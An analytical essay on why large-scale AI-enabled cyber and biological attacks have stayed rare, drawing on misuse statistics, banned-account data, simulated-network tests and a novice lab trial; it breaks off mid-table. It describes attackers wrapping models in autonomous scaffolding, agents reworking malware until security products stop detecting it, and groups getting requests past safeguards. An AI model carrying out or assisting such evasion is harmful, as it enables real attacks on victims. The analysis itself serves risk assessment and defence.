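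The same problem arises when barriers are imperfect. Suppose that safeguards and the target's defences each let through 1% of the 60 people in World A who use a model. The result would be 0.006 successful attacks a year. Removing either barrier would raise that to 0.6, an increase that could easily go unnoticed for a year or two, while removing both would raise it to 60. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, reports that many of the experts he interviewed thought of defences against biological attack as layers of Swiss cheese. Removing one layer matters less when the others are strong, and the effects of removing several multiply.

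Forecasts can also fail to separate the layers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a survey that asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity to imagine that AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 1.25%. That fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. The lower figure assumes both measures, so it gives no basis for crediting the whole drop to the AI companies.

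### What three quiet years prove

Surgeons have a similar problem when they report that a type of operation has caused no deaths so far. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) restates a rule for such cases. If a complication has not happened in n patients, its probability could still be as high as 3/n, at 95% confidence.

The rule applies to years as well as patients. If attacks happen independently at a constant rate of r a year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−rT), which falls to 5% when rT is about 3. So three years without an attack are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate of about one a year. Worlds A and B, with 0.3 attacks a year, would each have a 41% chance of three years without an attack, and ruling out their rate at the same confidence would take ten such years.

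For rarer harms, an absence of incidents provides almost no evidence about AI. Righetti puts the chance that a lone attacker somewhere in the world causes an epidemic in a given year at about 0.15%. He thinks this could rise to 1% if AI could coach people through both the laboratory work and the practical planning. The chance of three years without such an epidemic is 99.5% at the lower rate and 97% at the higher one. It would take about 300 years without one to rule out the higher rate with the usual 95% confidence. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that the lack of biological attacks sets an upper bound on the risk, but this bound is far too loose to show whether AI has made the risk seven times as high.

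An upper bound is also a poor best guess. After three years with no events, the best guess depends on prior beliefs. Even priors meant to be neutral give different results. One that treats all rates as equally likely gives an average estimate of 0.33 attacks a year, while another common choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives 0.17. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using whatever real information is available instead of reporting a cautious bound. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that cautious estimates compound when multiplied together. If an analyst sets each of the five factors three times too high to be safe, the product is 243 times too high.

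The calculation assumes that someone would have noticed an attack and that the rate was constant, and neither assumption is safe here. Models have improved so much that few or no attacks in 2024 would be weak evidence of what attackers can do with the models of late 2026. Terrorism also comes in waves, so a few calm years may just fall between two of them. Righetti cites figures in which jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five to more than 15 a year in the 2010s.

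### The factors move together

The release of a better model can change all five factors at once, which makes them harder to separate.

Competence is the most obvious example. In 1998, seven members of the hacker group L0pht told a US Senate committee that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) calls the claim partly bravado, but uses it to illustrate that serious hacking once took serious skill. Models can now break into networks, steal data and deploy ransomware with little detailed direction, so people can have the ability without the skill. This raises c, and it also raises m because someone who is competent only with a model's help has to use one.

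Motive may depend on how hard a person expects the task to be. Righetti observes that someone who expects a biological weapon to take a year and have a 1% chance of working is less likely to start than someone who expects it to take three months and have a 20% chance. N therefore depends partly on how hard people think the job is, although it is often treated as simply the number of malicious people.

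Meanwhile, providers tighten safeguards. Many AI companies follow "if-then" frameworks, which require certain protections for a model that shows a dangerous ability in testing. In April 2026 Anthropic went further and announced that it would withhold Claude Mythos Preview from the public because the model could find and exploit serious software flaws, as Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos Moment* recounts. Suppose a better model doubles c in World A from 0.02 to 0.04, and the provider responds by halving g from 0.1 to 0.05. The count stays at 0.3, so anyone watching only the count would miss both the doubled danger and the stronger safeguards that offset it.

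Targets respond as well. Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium* quotes an expert who says that when a cheap new way into computers appears, ransomware gangs all use it at once, and within a couple of weeks they have "used up" the vulnerable victims and attacks subside. More attackers can therefore lower each one's chance of success. A surge in attacks can also push victims to train staff and push software companies to fix flaws, which lowers s for later attackers.

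The factors are also correlated across people. The six attackers in World A who get past the safeguards are probably more skilled than the 54 who don't. If their attacks succeed 20% of the time, rather than the 5% average for all 60, the yearly count is 1.2 instead of 0.3. An analyst who used the average in the formula would underestimate the count by a factor of four. Murray, Barrett and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their method, which does not model how a higher chance of success might attract more attackers.

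### Where is all the AI-enabled cybercrime?

Malcolm Murray, lead author on both SaferAI papers, made an earlier attempt to separate the explanations in an essay (Murray, 2025). He took the physicist Enrico Fermi's question about alien civilisations, "Where is everybody?", and asked it about AI-enabled cybercrime. Murray argued that models had for years been better than the average person at coding and at writing convincing emails, so criminals should have been making much more visible use of them. He rated the plausibility of six explanations.

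Events in 2026 have cast the most doubt on the rating for AI's "jagged edge", the tendency of models to be good at some tasks and bad at others that look no harder. Uneven ability explains the absence of attacks well when a person has to supply every step that the model gets wrong. It explains it much less well now that some attackers, such as the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, have used agents for nearly all of an operation. Models may still be uneven, but the gaps in their ability no longer reliably stop an attack.

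The rating for defence is also less secure, though the evidence is mixed. Holding back Mythos Preview kept one powerful tool away from most attackers. But in June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI was increasing the speed and scale of threats. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interprets their view as being that nobody can limit such abilities to benign users any longer. If so, restricting access gives defenders some time, and the benefit depends on how they use it.

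Most of the attacks in the public ledger described earlier date from 2026, after Murray wrote, so the question has also changed to why so little AI-enabled cybercrime has been catastrophic. Plausibility ratings also cannot show how much each explanation contributes, because two explanations can both be true while one accounts for nearly all of the effect.

### Putting numbers on the factors

Researchers have tried to do better by estimating the factors directly. Most of their models also multiply the factors together, but they divide up the risk differently and vary widely in how they treat safeguards.

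| Model | What it calculates | Treatment of safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Murray, Quarks and colleagues, cyberattacks | Attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage | Assumes that attackers get around them |
| Righetti, lone-attacker epidemics | People × laboratory success × operational success × share who try × chance of an epidemic × deaths | Leaves them out of the main estimates |
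| *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* | Risk with the protected model − existing risk | Measures the extra time that they cost attackers |

The SaferAI models break each cyberattack into steps, such as getting in and moving through the network, and multiply the chances of completing them. Nine human experts estimated how AI would change the numbers for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight, the team had a language model play five different experts. At the level of the best AI in late 2025, the modeled risk was higher in seven of the nine scenarios. The size of the increase is much less certain, because when both groups estimated the same scenario, the humans predicted a far larger increase than the simulated experts, in places more than ten times as large. Murray, Quarks and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions,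 which seems right.

Their models assume that all the attackers in a scenario use AI fully and have unrestricted access to it, which sets both m and g to 1 in the five-factor formula. They leave out safeguards because they argue that determined attackers could still get around those on the best models, and they suggest adding a factor for access as safeguards improve. Without that factor, the models can be used to estimate how dangerous AI would be in attackers' hands, but not to explain why attacks are rare.

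This also makes the models harder to test. Murray, Barrett and colleagues say that if a model predicted a tenfold rise in damage and none appeared, that would be strong evidence against the model. But a model that assumes safeguards never work would predict too much damage if safeguards stopped 90% of attackers, even if its other estimates were perfect. Low adoption would have the same effect. At best, the gap between predicted and actual damage could reveal the product of m and g.

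Righetti's model separates competence from motive more clearly. If AI coached people in both laboratory work and planning, he estimates that the number able to engineer a virus would rise from 89,000 to 981,000, an elevenfold increase. The yearly chance of an epidemic would rise only sevenfold, because most of the newcomers have less biological training and he assumes such people are less likely to try. Motive still depends partly on competence in his model, since he doubles the rate at which science graduates attempt an attack once AI can help them. The rate itself is largely guesswork, as he says, because nobody knows how many people would try to cause an epidemic if they could.

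*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) sets out how a developer could argue that its safeguards are good enough. Testers measure how long it takes to get past the safeguards, and the developer then estimates how many would-be attackers would spend that much time. This is more realistic than a fixed g, since an obstacle that stops a casual attacker may only delay a determined one. In his work on persistence, Righetti estimates that about half of would-be attackers drop out each time the required effort doubles, so that of those willing to spend one month on an attack, 16% would spend six and 8% would spend twelve. On those figures, a safeguard that doubled the total time needed would halve the number of attackers who finished, even if it did not make the attack impossible.

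Some critics object to how risks are broken into factors. In the discussion of *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a forum post about SaferAI's approach, one objection was that experts would do better to judge directly whether an attacker could complete a step with a given model than to infer it from the model's test score. SaferAI replied that it is adding richer evidence, such as trials on simulated networks and records of real incidents. Better evidence would improve the estimates of c and s, but m and g would remain unknown unless someone measured them too.

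### Changing one factor at a time

To isolate a factor, researchers need to observe it changing while the others stay constant. Competence is the easiest to isolate because researchers can vary it themselves. They can randomly give some volunteers a model and others only ordinary tools, then compare how many in each group complete the task. Motive, safeguards and real targets don't affect the comparison, as long as the model doesn't refuse.

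A change in a model's price or availability would be useful for estimating m if the model's abilities and safeguards stayed the same. If AI-assisted attacks then fell but the total number of attacks did not, attackers must have had adequate substitutes.

A clean test of g requires a provider to loosen or tighten the safeguards on an existing model on a known date. xAI's changes to its Grok image generator come close to this. Releasing an open-weight model is a less clean test because it removes the provider's oversight but may also bring new abilities and lower costs.

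Phishing offers a natural experiment on how conditions outside the model affect misuse. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) describes figures from an industry group that tracks phishing attacks. The attacks rose gradually until March 2023 and then dropped suddenly, which the group attributed to the closure of Freenom, a service that gave away internet domain names. Chatbots could write emails just as well after Freenom closed as before. The drop suggests that the supply of free domain names limited phishers more than their ability to write good emails did, though Lukošiūtė and Swanda allow that criminals may have been slow to adopt AI.

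Motive is the hardest factor to isolate because it seldom changes alone. A war can make many more people want to attack a country's computers, and researchers could compare the weeks before and after it starts, while the available models are the same. But war also brings government money and makes attackers less afraid of retaliation.

Even a well-controlled test of one factor can mislead if either of two barriers is enough to prevent misuse, because removing one leaves the other in place. Testers then have to remove both, and for a bank or a power station they can do that safely only in a simulation.

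## Capability: what models add to an attack and what they leave undone

Perhaps large-scale misuse is rare because models do not yet add enough to an attack. An attack is a series of steps, like the crime scripts described earlier, and the hardest remaining step limits the result, no matter how many others a model makes easy. The remaining work also limits speed. If a model did nine-tenths of the work instantly, the attacker would finish at most ten times faster, because the last tenth would take as long as before.

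Models can therefore improve for years with little effect on harm, which can then rise quickly once a model manages the last hard step. Weak capability could explain why large-scale misuse was rare in 2024 without explaining why it is rare in late 2026. The explanation could also still hold for biological weapons after it has stopped holding for hacking, because the hardest steps are different.

### Test scores, uplift and harm

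A model's test score measures only what the model can do on a set task, though people often treat it as a measure of danger. Uplift, meaning how much the model helps an attacker, also depends on the attacker's expertise. A novice may not know what to ask or may miss a wrong answer, and an expert may not need the help. For harm to occur, someone must also carry out the attack, and the victim's defences must fail.

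*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) measured how much language models helped novices answer biology questions and solve coding problems on a computer. Some novices had access to models, while others had only the internet. Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The study's headline figure, "4.16×" more accurate, is a ratio of odds; accuracy was about 3.5 times as high. On one virology test, the average score was 0.277 with a model and 0.051 without. Novices with models often came close to experts' scores or beat them, but none of the tasks required them to make anything physical.

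Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm an attacker causes with AI than without it, and looks for it in the speed, scale and depth of an operation. Its investigators never see the same attacker working without the model, so they have to estimate uplift by judgement. Experiments do have a comparison group, but they don't involve real attackers or victims.

### What 832 banned accounts used Claude for

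*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found the accounts. The researchers chose these from a larger number banned that year because Anthropic knew enough about what the users were doing to classify it. They summarised each account's activity and matched it to ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, which produced 13,873 observations of 482 techniques.

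| Activity | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing tools, mostly malware | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a computer | 55.9% |
| Weakening a target's defences | 54.9% |
| Moving through a breached network | 6.5% |

This seems to support the capability explanation, since most users wanted help with preparation and few used the model for the difficult, improvised work inside someone else's network. The 6.5% could also be low because many of these people never got into a network, and some who did may have preferred to work by hand or with ordinary tools. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know how many account holders got into a network and how well the model performed for those who asked it to help there.

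#### A score that adds instead of multiplying

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds together signals about the user's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm requested, and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second.

Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero anywhere makes the total zero. Guru and colleagues used addition instead because they wanted to know which users deserve defenders' attention. Someone who has built working malware but has no known victim would score zero on impact, and multiplying would make their total risk zero too.

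That is sensible for an early-warning system, but it makes the score a poor guide to harm. In the chain argument, the steps multiply, because one impossible step stops an attack. An additive score can rise even if that step gets no easier. Guru and colleagues state that their scores do not predict whether attacks will succeed, so the rise to 56% does not mean that more attacks succeeded.

Riskier behaviour may not explain the whole rise, since Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. If Anthropic became better at spotting activity inside breached networks, it would ban more high-risk users even if their share of all misusers stayed the same. Detection could explain the whole rise only if accounts of medium or higher risk had become about two and a half times as likely to enter the sample, relative to low-risk accounts. That would be a big change, but not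 an impossible one, because Anthropic has been adjusting its detection to find the riskiest users.

There is some evidence of a real shift. Between the two halves of the year, observations of users looking up accounts on a target's systems rose 8.9% and observations of automated data theft rose 6.2%, while tool development fell 12% and phishing fell 8.6%. These changes are modest next to the jump in risk ratings, and the median number of techniques per account stayed at 16. But a small increase in many scores can push many accounts over a cut-off. Misuse probably did move towards live attacks, but by less than the 33% and 56% suggest.

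### When the model runs the operation

One account received the maximum risk score of 100. It belonged to a group that Anthropic suspected was state-sponsored, and whose espionage campaign the company disclosed in November 2025. The group broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. According to Guru and colleagues, the account used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts and fewer than several low-risk ones.

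The group differed from the others in how it combined the techniques. It built software around Claude, known as scaffolding, that let the model run commands, examine the results and choose what to do next. Claude could then scout a target, break in, move through the network and take data with little human involvement.

This weakens the capability argument, because linking the steps of an attack used to be one of the hard parts. Someone who copies a chatbot's suggestions into a live network has to understand the results and react to them, whereas an agent can do both. By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that every class of attacker it investigated had started using agents this way, and that anyone could download software that reproduced much of the scaffolding.

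#### The Russian espionage case

GTG-20006 is Anthropic's label for the Russian-speaking spies described earlier, who attacked hotel guests and stole national identity records. Their methods and targets fit Russian state espionage. They planned or carried out attacks on more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and used AI at every stage, from researching targets to organising hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data.

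GTG-20006's approach to detection matters most for the chain argument. Security companies normally slow spying groups down by learning to recognise their malware, which forces the groups to spend time building more. GTG-20006 had agents that checked whether security products detected its malware and altered any that was detected until it passed. People stepped in mainly to refine the process. Anthropic concludes that, "at least in theory", capable attackers can now get around new detections faster than defenders can produce them.

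The case is less informative about uplift. A state espionage service could presumably have attacked many of these organisations without AI, given more staff or time. Anthropic found that none of the cyber operations in its September 2026 report relied on a technique entirely new to defenders. The model seems to have done a great deal of skilled work, which let the group do more of what such groups already did.

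Anthropic argues that an operation's autonomy is separate from the harm it causes. In several of the most serious breaches it found, a person directed every step. People also generally decided whom to attack, how to interpret the stolen data and how to profit from it.

Models are starting to ease another traditional constraint, the supply of exploits (code that takes advantage of software flaws). One Chinese-speaking group had agents search continuously for unknown flaws, and one of its workflows produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Even if only a few were real, a small group would once have struggled to find that many in that time.

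### The UK tests on a hardened network

Real cases show what attackers did with the models they could get. To find out what the best models can do, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs them on simulated networks. The hardest of these, Zero Energy, represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Earlier test networks contained a weak route for the model to find, but AISI planted none in this one.

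AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the details.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
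| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in twelve runs are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 78%, which would still be high. The models received only a goal, and AISI observed them forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools, behaviour it had not seen on its earlier networks. This is strong evidence that models can do more than repeat known tricks.

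However, the test conditions differed from a real attack in many ways. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) and *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) list most of them.

| Condition | Probable effect on the attacker |
|---|---|
| AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards | Easier than for members of the public |
| Automated protection ran, but no security team watched or responded | Easier |
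| A configuration error let the models reach protected internal services from the start | Easier |
| One Windows protection was off, and updates dated from before September 2026 | Easier |
| The network was small, with no cloud services or real users | Unclear, with less to search but fewer ways in |
| The models had no login details, internet access or human help | Harder |

Because of the configuration error, the test was closer to an attack by someone who already has a foothold than to one starting from outside. That is a real limitation, but attackers often get a foothold by stealing or buying someone's login. The absence of a security team is a bigger limitation. The models spent many hours experimenting, and a person watching the network might have noticed and cut them off. The test cannot show whether the models would have avoided detection, kept their access or done serious damage.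 However, AISI regards the results as a minimum and expects that better scaffolding, a larger budget or a human guide could improve them.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that evaluates models' hacking abilities, reports tests on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14%, 15% and 17%. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite". Both did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so human ratings of difficulty may be a poor guide to which systems a model can break.

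### How far capability still limits cyberattacks

Limited capability is a good explanation for why large-scale AI misuse was rare in the early years. Before Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, no publicly released model had completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network, even though the network was small, weakly defended and had a planted way in. Attackers had to do much of the hard work themselves or build scaffolding to make up for the model's weaknesses, as the group behind the November 2025 campaign did.

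By late 2026, the explanation no longer works for ordinary breaches, because models can carry out an attack from beginning to end and many real targets are easier than Zero Energy. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that they mostly got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details. These incidents show that a break-in can require little ability, although they were not misuse.

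Attackers also may not have had access to the abilities that AISI found in its tests. In the cases Anthropic reported in September 2026, all the attackers used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and it found no malicious cyber activity on its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. If attackers can't use the best models, that would help explain why the worst misuse has not happened, but the limit would be on access rather than on what models can do.

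Capability may still limit the most damaging attacks. Nobody has publicly shown a model staying hidden for weeks from a competent security team, and models failed to break into the hardest of Irregular's real systems. No test has measured whether a model could turn access to one company into damage on the scale of NotPetya.

The NCSC's observations of real attacks fit this account. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency observed a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026, but that none of the exploited weaknesses were new. In early November 2026, the NCSC's chief executive attributed the danger to old vulnerabilities that attackers can now find and exploit on a huge scale, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). If AI mainly multiplies familiar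 attacks, the number of incidents should grow well before the size of the worst ones does, and so far that is roughly what has happened.

### Novices in a real laboratory

Making a biological weapon involves physical work that a language model cannot do, and early public studies mostly left this work out. In a 2024 study by the American research organisation RAND, teams planned biological attacks on paper. Plans made with a language model were not significantly more workable than those made with only the internet. The models were much weaker than today's, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

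*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested hands-on work in the largest trial of its kind. Previous laboratory studies were short or had ten participants or fewer. The research organisation Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them up to 39 four-hour laboratory sessions between June and August 2025.

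The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone worked alone on five tasks: measuring liquids, keeping cells alive, assembling DNA, producing the virus and measuring genetic material. Together, the tasks represented making a virus from a known genetic sequence, but used a virus not known to cause disease. Participants received goals but no instructions, and could try as often as they liked. The main outcome was whether they completed the middle three tasks.

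| Outcome | With models | Internet only | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.759 |
| Completed the cell task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Completed the cell task, among those who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

So the models made no visible difference to the main outcome. But only nine people completed the three tasks, four with models and five without. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. They calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

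Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to AI makes success on a typical task of this sort 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the planned one. Still, it suggests a modest benefit and makes a very large one unlikely. The group with models also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

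The one exception was the final step of assembling DNA, which best illustrates the chain argument. Most participants could keep cells alive without AI, and more succeeded with the models' help. But most failed to assemble the DNA, and AI did not improve their results at this step. The models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials for it.

#### Hands-on skill and materials

Experts often argue that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, such as how to judge by eye whether cells are healthy, which people pick up by watching and practising. Participants' opinions support this. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, and the people with models considered them less useful by the end than in the second week.

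However, the results also give reason to doubt that tacit knowledge is a strong barrier. The researchers had expected keeping cells alive to be difficult because it relies on such knowledge, yet more than half of the internet-only group managed it. Part of the difficulty in assembling the DNA was choosing the right pieces and materials, which is an information problem that better models could solve. The physical barrier may therefore be lower than the 5.2% suggests.

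Other parts of the trial made the work easier than it would be for an attacker. Active Site provided an equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into a complete project. An attacker would have to find a place to work and obtain materials without drawing attention. A model can give advice on how to do this, but it cannot supply the materials. But an attacker might have far longer than the participants' 156 hours, so the trial does not show what a determined person could do in a year.

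The age of the models is the other reason for caution. Participants started with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and had GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks. By December 2026 most of these models were about a year and a half old. Anthropic says that its 2025 models clearly tested well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a skilled person do dangerous biological research, but that it can no longer give that assurance about its current ones. The trial is therefore decent evidence that limited capability helped prevent AI-aided biological attacks by novices up to 2025, but much weaker evidence about 2026.

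It also leaves out skilled people, who may have more to gain. In one case Anthropic investigated, a user had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application for virus research, including the experimental design, in about an hour. The laboratory named in the application already had high-containment facilities. Anthropic does not assert that the scientists in its biology cases intended harm. But help with planning and analysis could remove a larger share of the remaining obstacles for someone who already has the skill and materials to do the physical work. No public trial has measured how much models help such people in the laboratory.

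### A failed rocket test in Yemen

Anthropic also banned a group in northern Yemen that was working on a guided rocket and longer-range missiles. Its members used Claude in place of human engineers to develop guidance software. They ran several copies at once, one to write code, another to do research and a third to review the code. Safeguards blocked many of their requests, but not all. The group tested its work in a flight simulation and later fired a real rocket.

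The test appears to have failed, because within hours the group went back to Claude to ask what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the group ever fielded a working weapon. A small group could now produce the software without its own engineers, but the software had not been enough for a successful flight.

The cause of the failure is not public. It could have been the hardware or the guidance software. If it was the software, the model's work may have been at fault. Early rocket tests often fail even in well-funded national programmes, so one failure is weak evidence about whether the group would eventually have succeeded.

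The case does show that a failed attempt is harder to repeat in the physical world. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, fourteen independent attempts have a better than even chance of producing at least one success. Fourteen runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's network would cost about $2,400 at the median price, and could all happen at once. A real victim might notice the early failures and block later attempts, but trying again would still cost little. Fourteen rockets require fourteen sets of parts and a launch site, and someone could notice any of the launches.

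## Attackers and targets: motive, competence and reachable victims

Even a model that could guide someone through every step of an attack would do no harm until somebody chose to use it that way. A common explanation for the lack of attacks with weapons that could kill thousands is that very few people want to kill on that scale, and few of those people have the skill and organisation to do it.

The number of capable attackers depends heavily on how often motive and skill occur in the same person. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one person in a million wants mass casualties and one in a thousand has the necessary skills. If the traits are unrelated, about eight of the world's eight billion people have both. If skilled people are only a tenth as likely as others to have the motive, about one does.

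### How rare is the wish to kill thousands?

*Overlooking the obvious*, an opinion article in Breaking Defense, points out that terrorists already kill thousands of people a year with guns and explosives. Willingness to kill strangers is therefore not extraordinarily rare, but attempts to kill huge numbers of them with unconventional weapons are. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, written about a decade after the September 11 attacks, counts only two known non-state efforts to make and spread anthrax or an airborne biological weapon. One was by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo in the 1990s, and the other was the mailing of anthrax to American journalists and politicians in 2001, which killed five people. No terrorist has yet carried out a nuclear or radiological attack.

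*A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that several senior public figures and political scientists predicted a mass-casualty attack with weapons of mass destruction within five or ten years. Roughly 25 years after Aum was active, nothing on the scale they feared had happened.

However, this record of attempted biological attacks leaves out people who would like to kill thousands but think it impossible. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* summarises interviews in which some former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram said they were open to mass-casualty weapons, although the group was using AI only for conventional warfare. If biological attacks became easier, more people might therefore attempt them than the record suggests.

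### A cult with money and scientists

Aum Shinrikyo is the best test of whether competence is a separate barrier, because its motive is clear. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, came to believe that the cult should hasten the apocalypse. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members and two dozen properties in Japan, as well as offices in three other countries, and it was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had done doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a physician. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) reconstructs what the cult did, partly from interviews with senior members, some on death row. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that research, summarises the findings on biological weapons.

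In 1990 the cult tried to make botulinum toxin, an extremely potent poison. Danzig and colleagues estimate that it produced 450 tonnes of liquid. The liquid had no effect on the cult's test mice, and a member who slipped into a tank and nearly drowned did not fall ill. Members sprayed it from trucks anyway, near Japan's parliament, an airport and two American naval bases. The spraying seems to have harmed nobody, and the authorities did not notice it. Three years later the cult sprayed anthrax bacteria, apparently from a harmless vaccine strain, and again hurt no one. Only its chemical weapons killed people. The most notorious attack, the 1995 release of the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killed 14.

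Aum's biological efforts most likely failed because the cult never had a dangerous strain. But Bleek calls the failure overdetermined. Even with a better strain, the cult would probably have struggled to grow it, exposed its own members, and spread it too poorly to make many other people ill. A tool that solved only one of these problems would have left the others in place.

Some of the problems were organisational rather than technical. A chatbot could have told Aum's scientists that their liquid was harmless, but tests on mice had already given them good reason to think so, and they sprayed it anyway. Better information will not necessarily improve a group's results if followers are afraid to bring their leader bad news. *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* suggests that terrorists may face a major hurdle within their own organisations, and that cults may be especially unsuited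 to the work.

Fear of discovery also made the task harder. The cult didn't try to order bacteria from a legitimate collection, apparently because it thought investigators could trace the purchase. Instead, it collected soil in one case and relied on a sympathiser in the other. In criminology's terms, the suppliers acted as guardians without having to turn down an order. Luck also played a part. When police arrested three of the cult's leaders over a fraudulent land purchase in 1990, members thought a raid was imminent and dismantled their weapons facilities. Other guardians failed to identify the anthrax spraying. Neighbours complained about a foul smell and the police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack.

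In CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Richard Danzig says Aum did better with chemicals because growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas someone with the right training can make a chemical agent by following a recipe. Language models are better at supplying recipes than at teaching that feel, so Aum's experience suggests that they could help with chemical weapons sooner than with biological ones. The laboratory trial described earlier weakens this inference somewhat, since many novices learned to keep cells alive without much trouble.

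Aum is only one case, and a strange one. Its members also looked into earthquake machines and mirrors in space several miles wide. Bleek thinks that bungling explains Aum's failure about as well as the inherent difficulty does, and that later groups may be less inept. The FBI concluded that one scientist at an American army biodefence laboratory had sent the anthrax letters, though he died before any trial. If the FBI was right, one insider with the right training and access killed people with a biological weapon, which a rich cult of thousands had failed to do.

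Ordinary terrorist groups also depend on a few skilled people. Broekaert and Clarke, in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, describe how Islamic State's engineers improved the group's vehicle bombs by trial and error in Iraq and Syria. Towards the end of the battle of Mosul in 2017, the bombs got worse and killed fewer people, mainly because so many of the engineers were dead, even though the group still had its motive and presumably its written instructions.

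### When a model supplies the competence

The main objection to the scarcity argument is that AI can increase the number of competent attackers without changing anyone's motives. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, raised it in a January 2026 essay. Gizmodo's *Anthropic CEO Worries Humanity May Not Be Mature Enough for Advanced AI* quotes his worry that AI would raise the loner "who wants to kill people but lacks the discipline or skill" to the level of a virologist with a PhD.

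Schneier on Security suggests why skill and murderous intent have rarely gone together. Any doctor knows how to poison people, and many virus researchers know how to make a biological weapon, but the years it takes to learn these things also teach a moral code. A reader's comment under the essay adds that supervisors tend to fail students they consider dangerous, and that people with poor self-control seldom finish such long courses. In both accounts, dangerous experts are scarce because of how people acquire expertise. Someone who gets the same ability from a model has not spent a decade among colleagues who might have changed his mind or reported him.

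Suppose, for example, that 1,000 people want to carry out a particular kind of attack, that everyone competent to do it tries once a year, and that each attempt has a 1% chance of success. If a model raises the competent share from 1% to 10%, the number of attempts per year rises from 10 to 100. The last two rows of the table show what happens if only some of the 90 newly competent people use the model.

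| Situation | Attempts a year | Expected successes a year | Chance of at least one success in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
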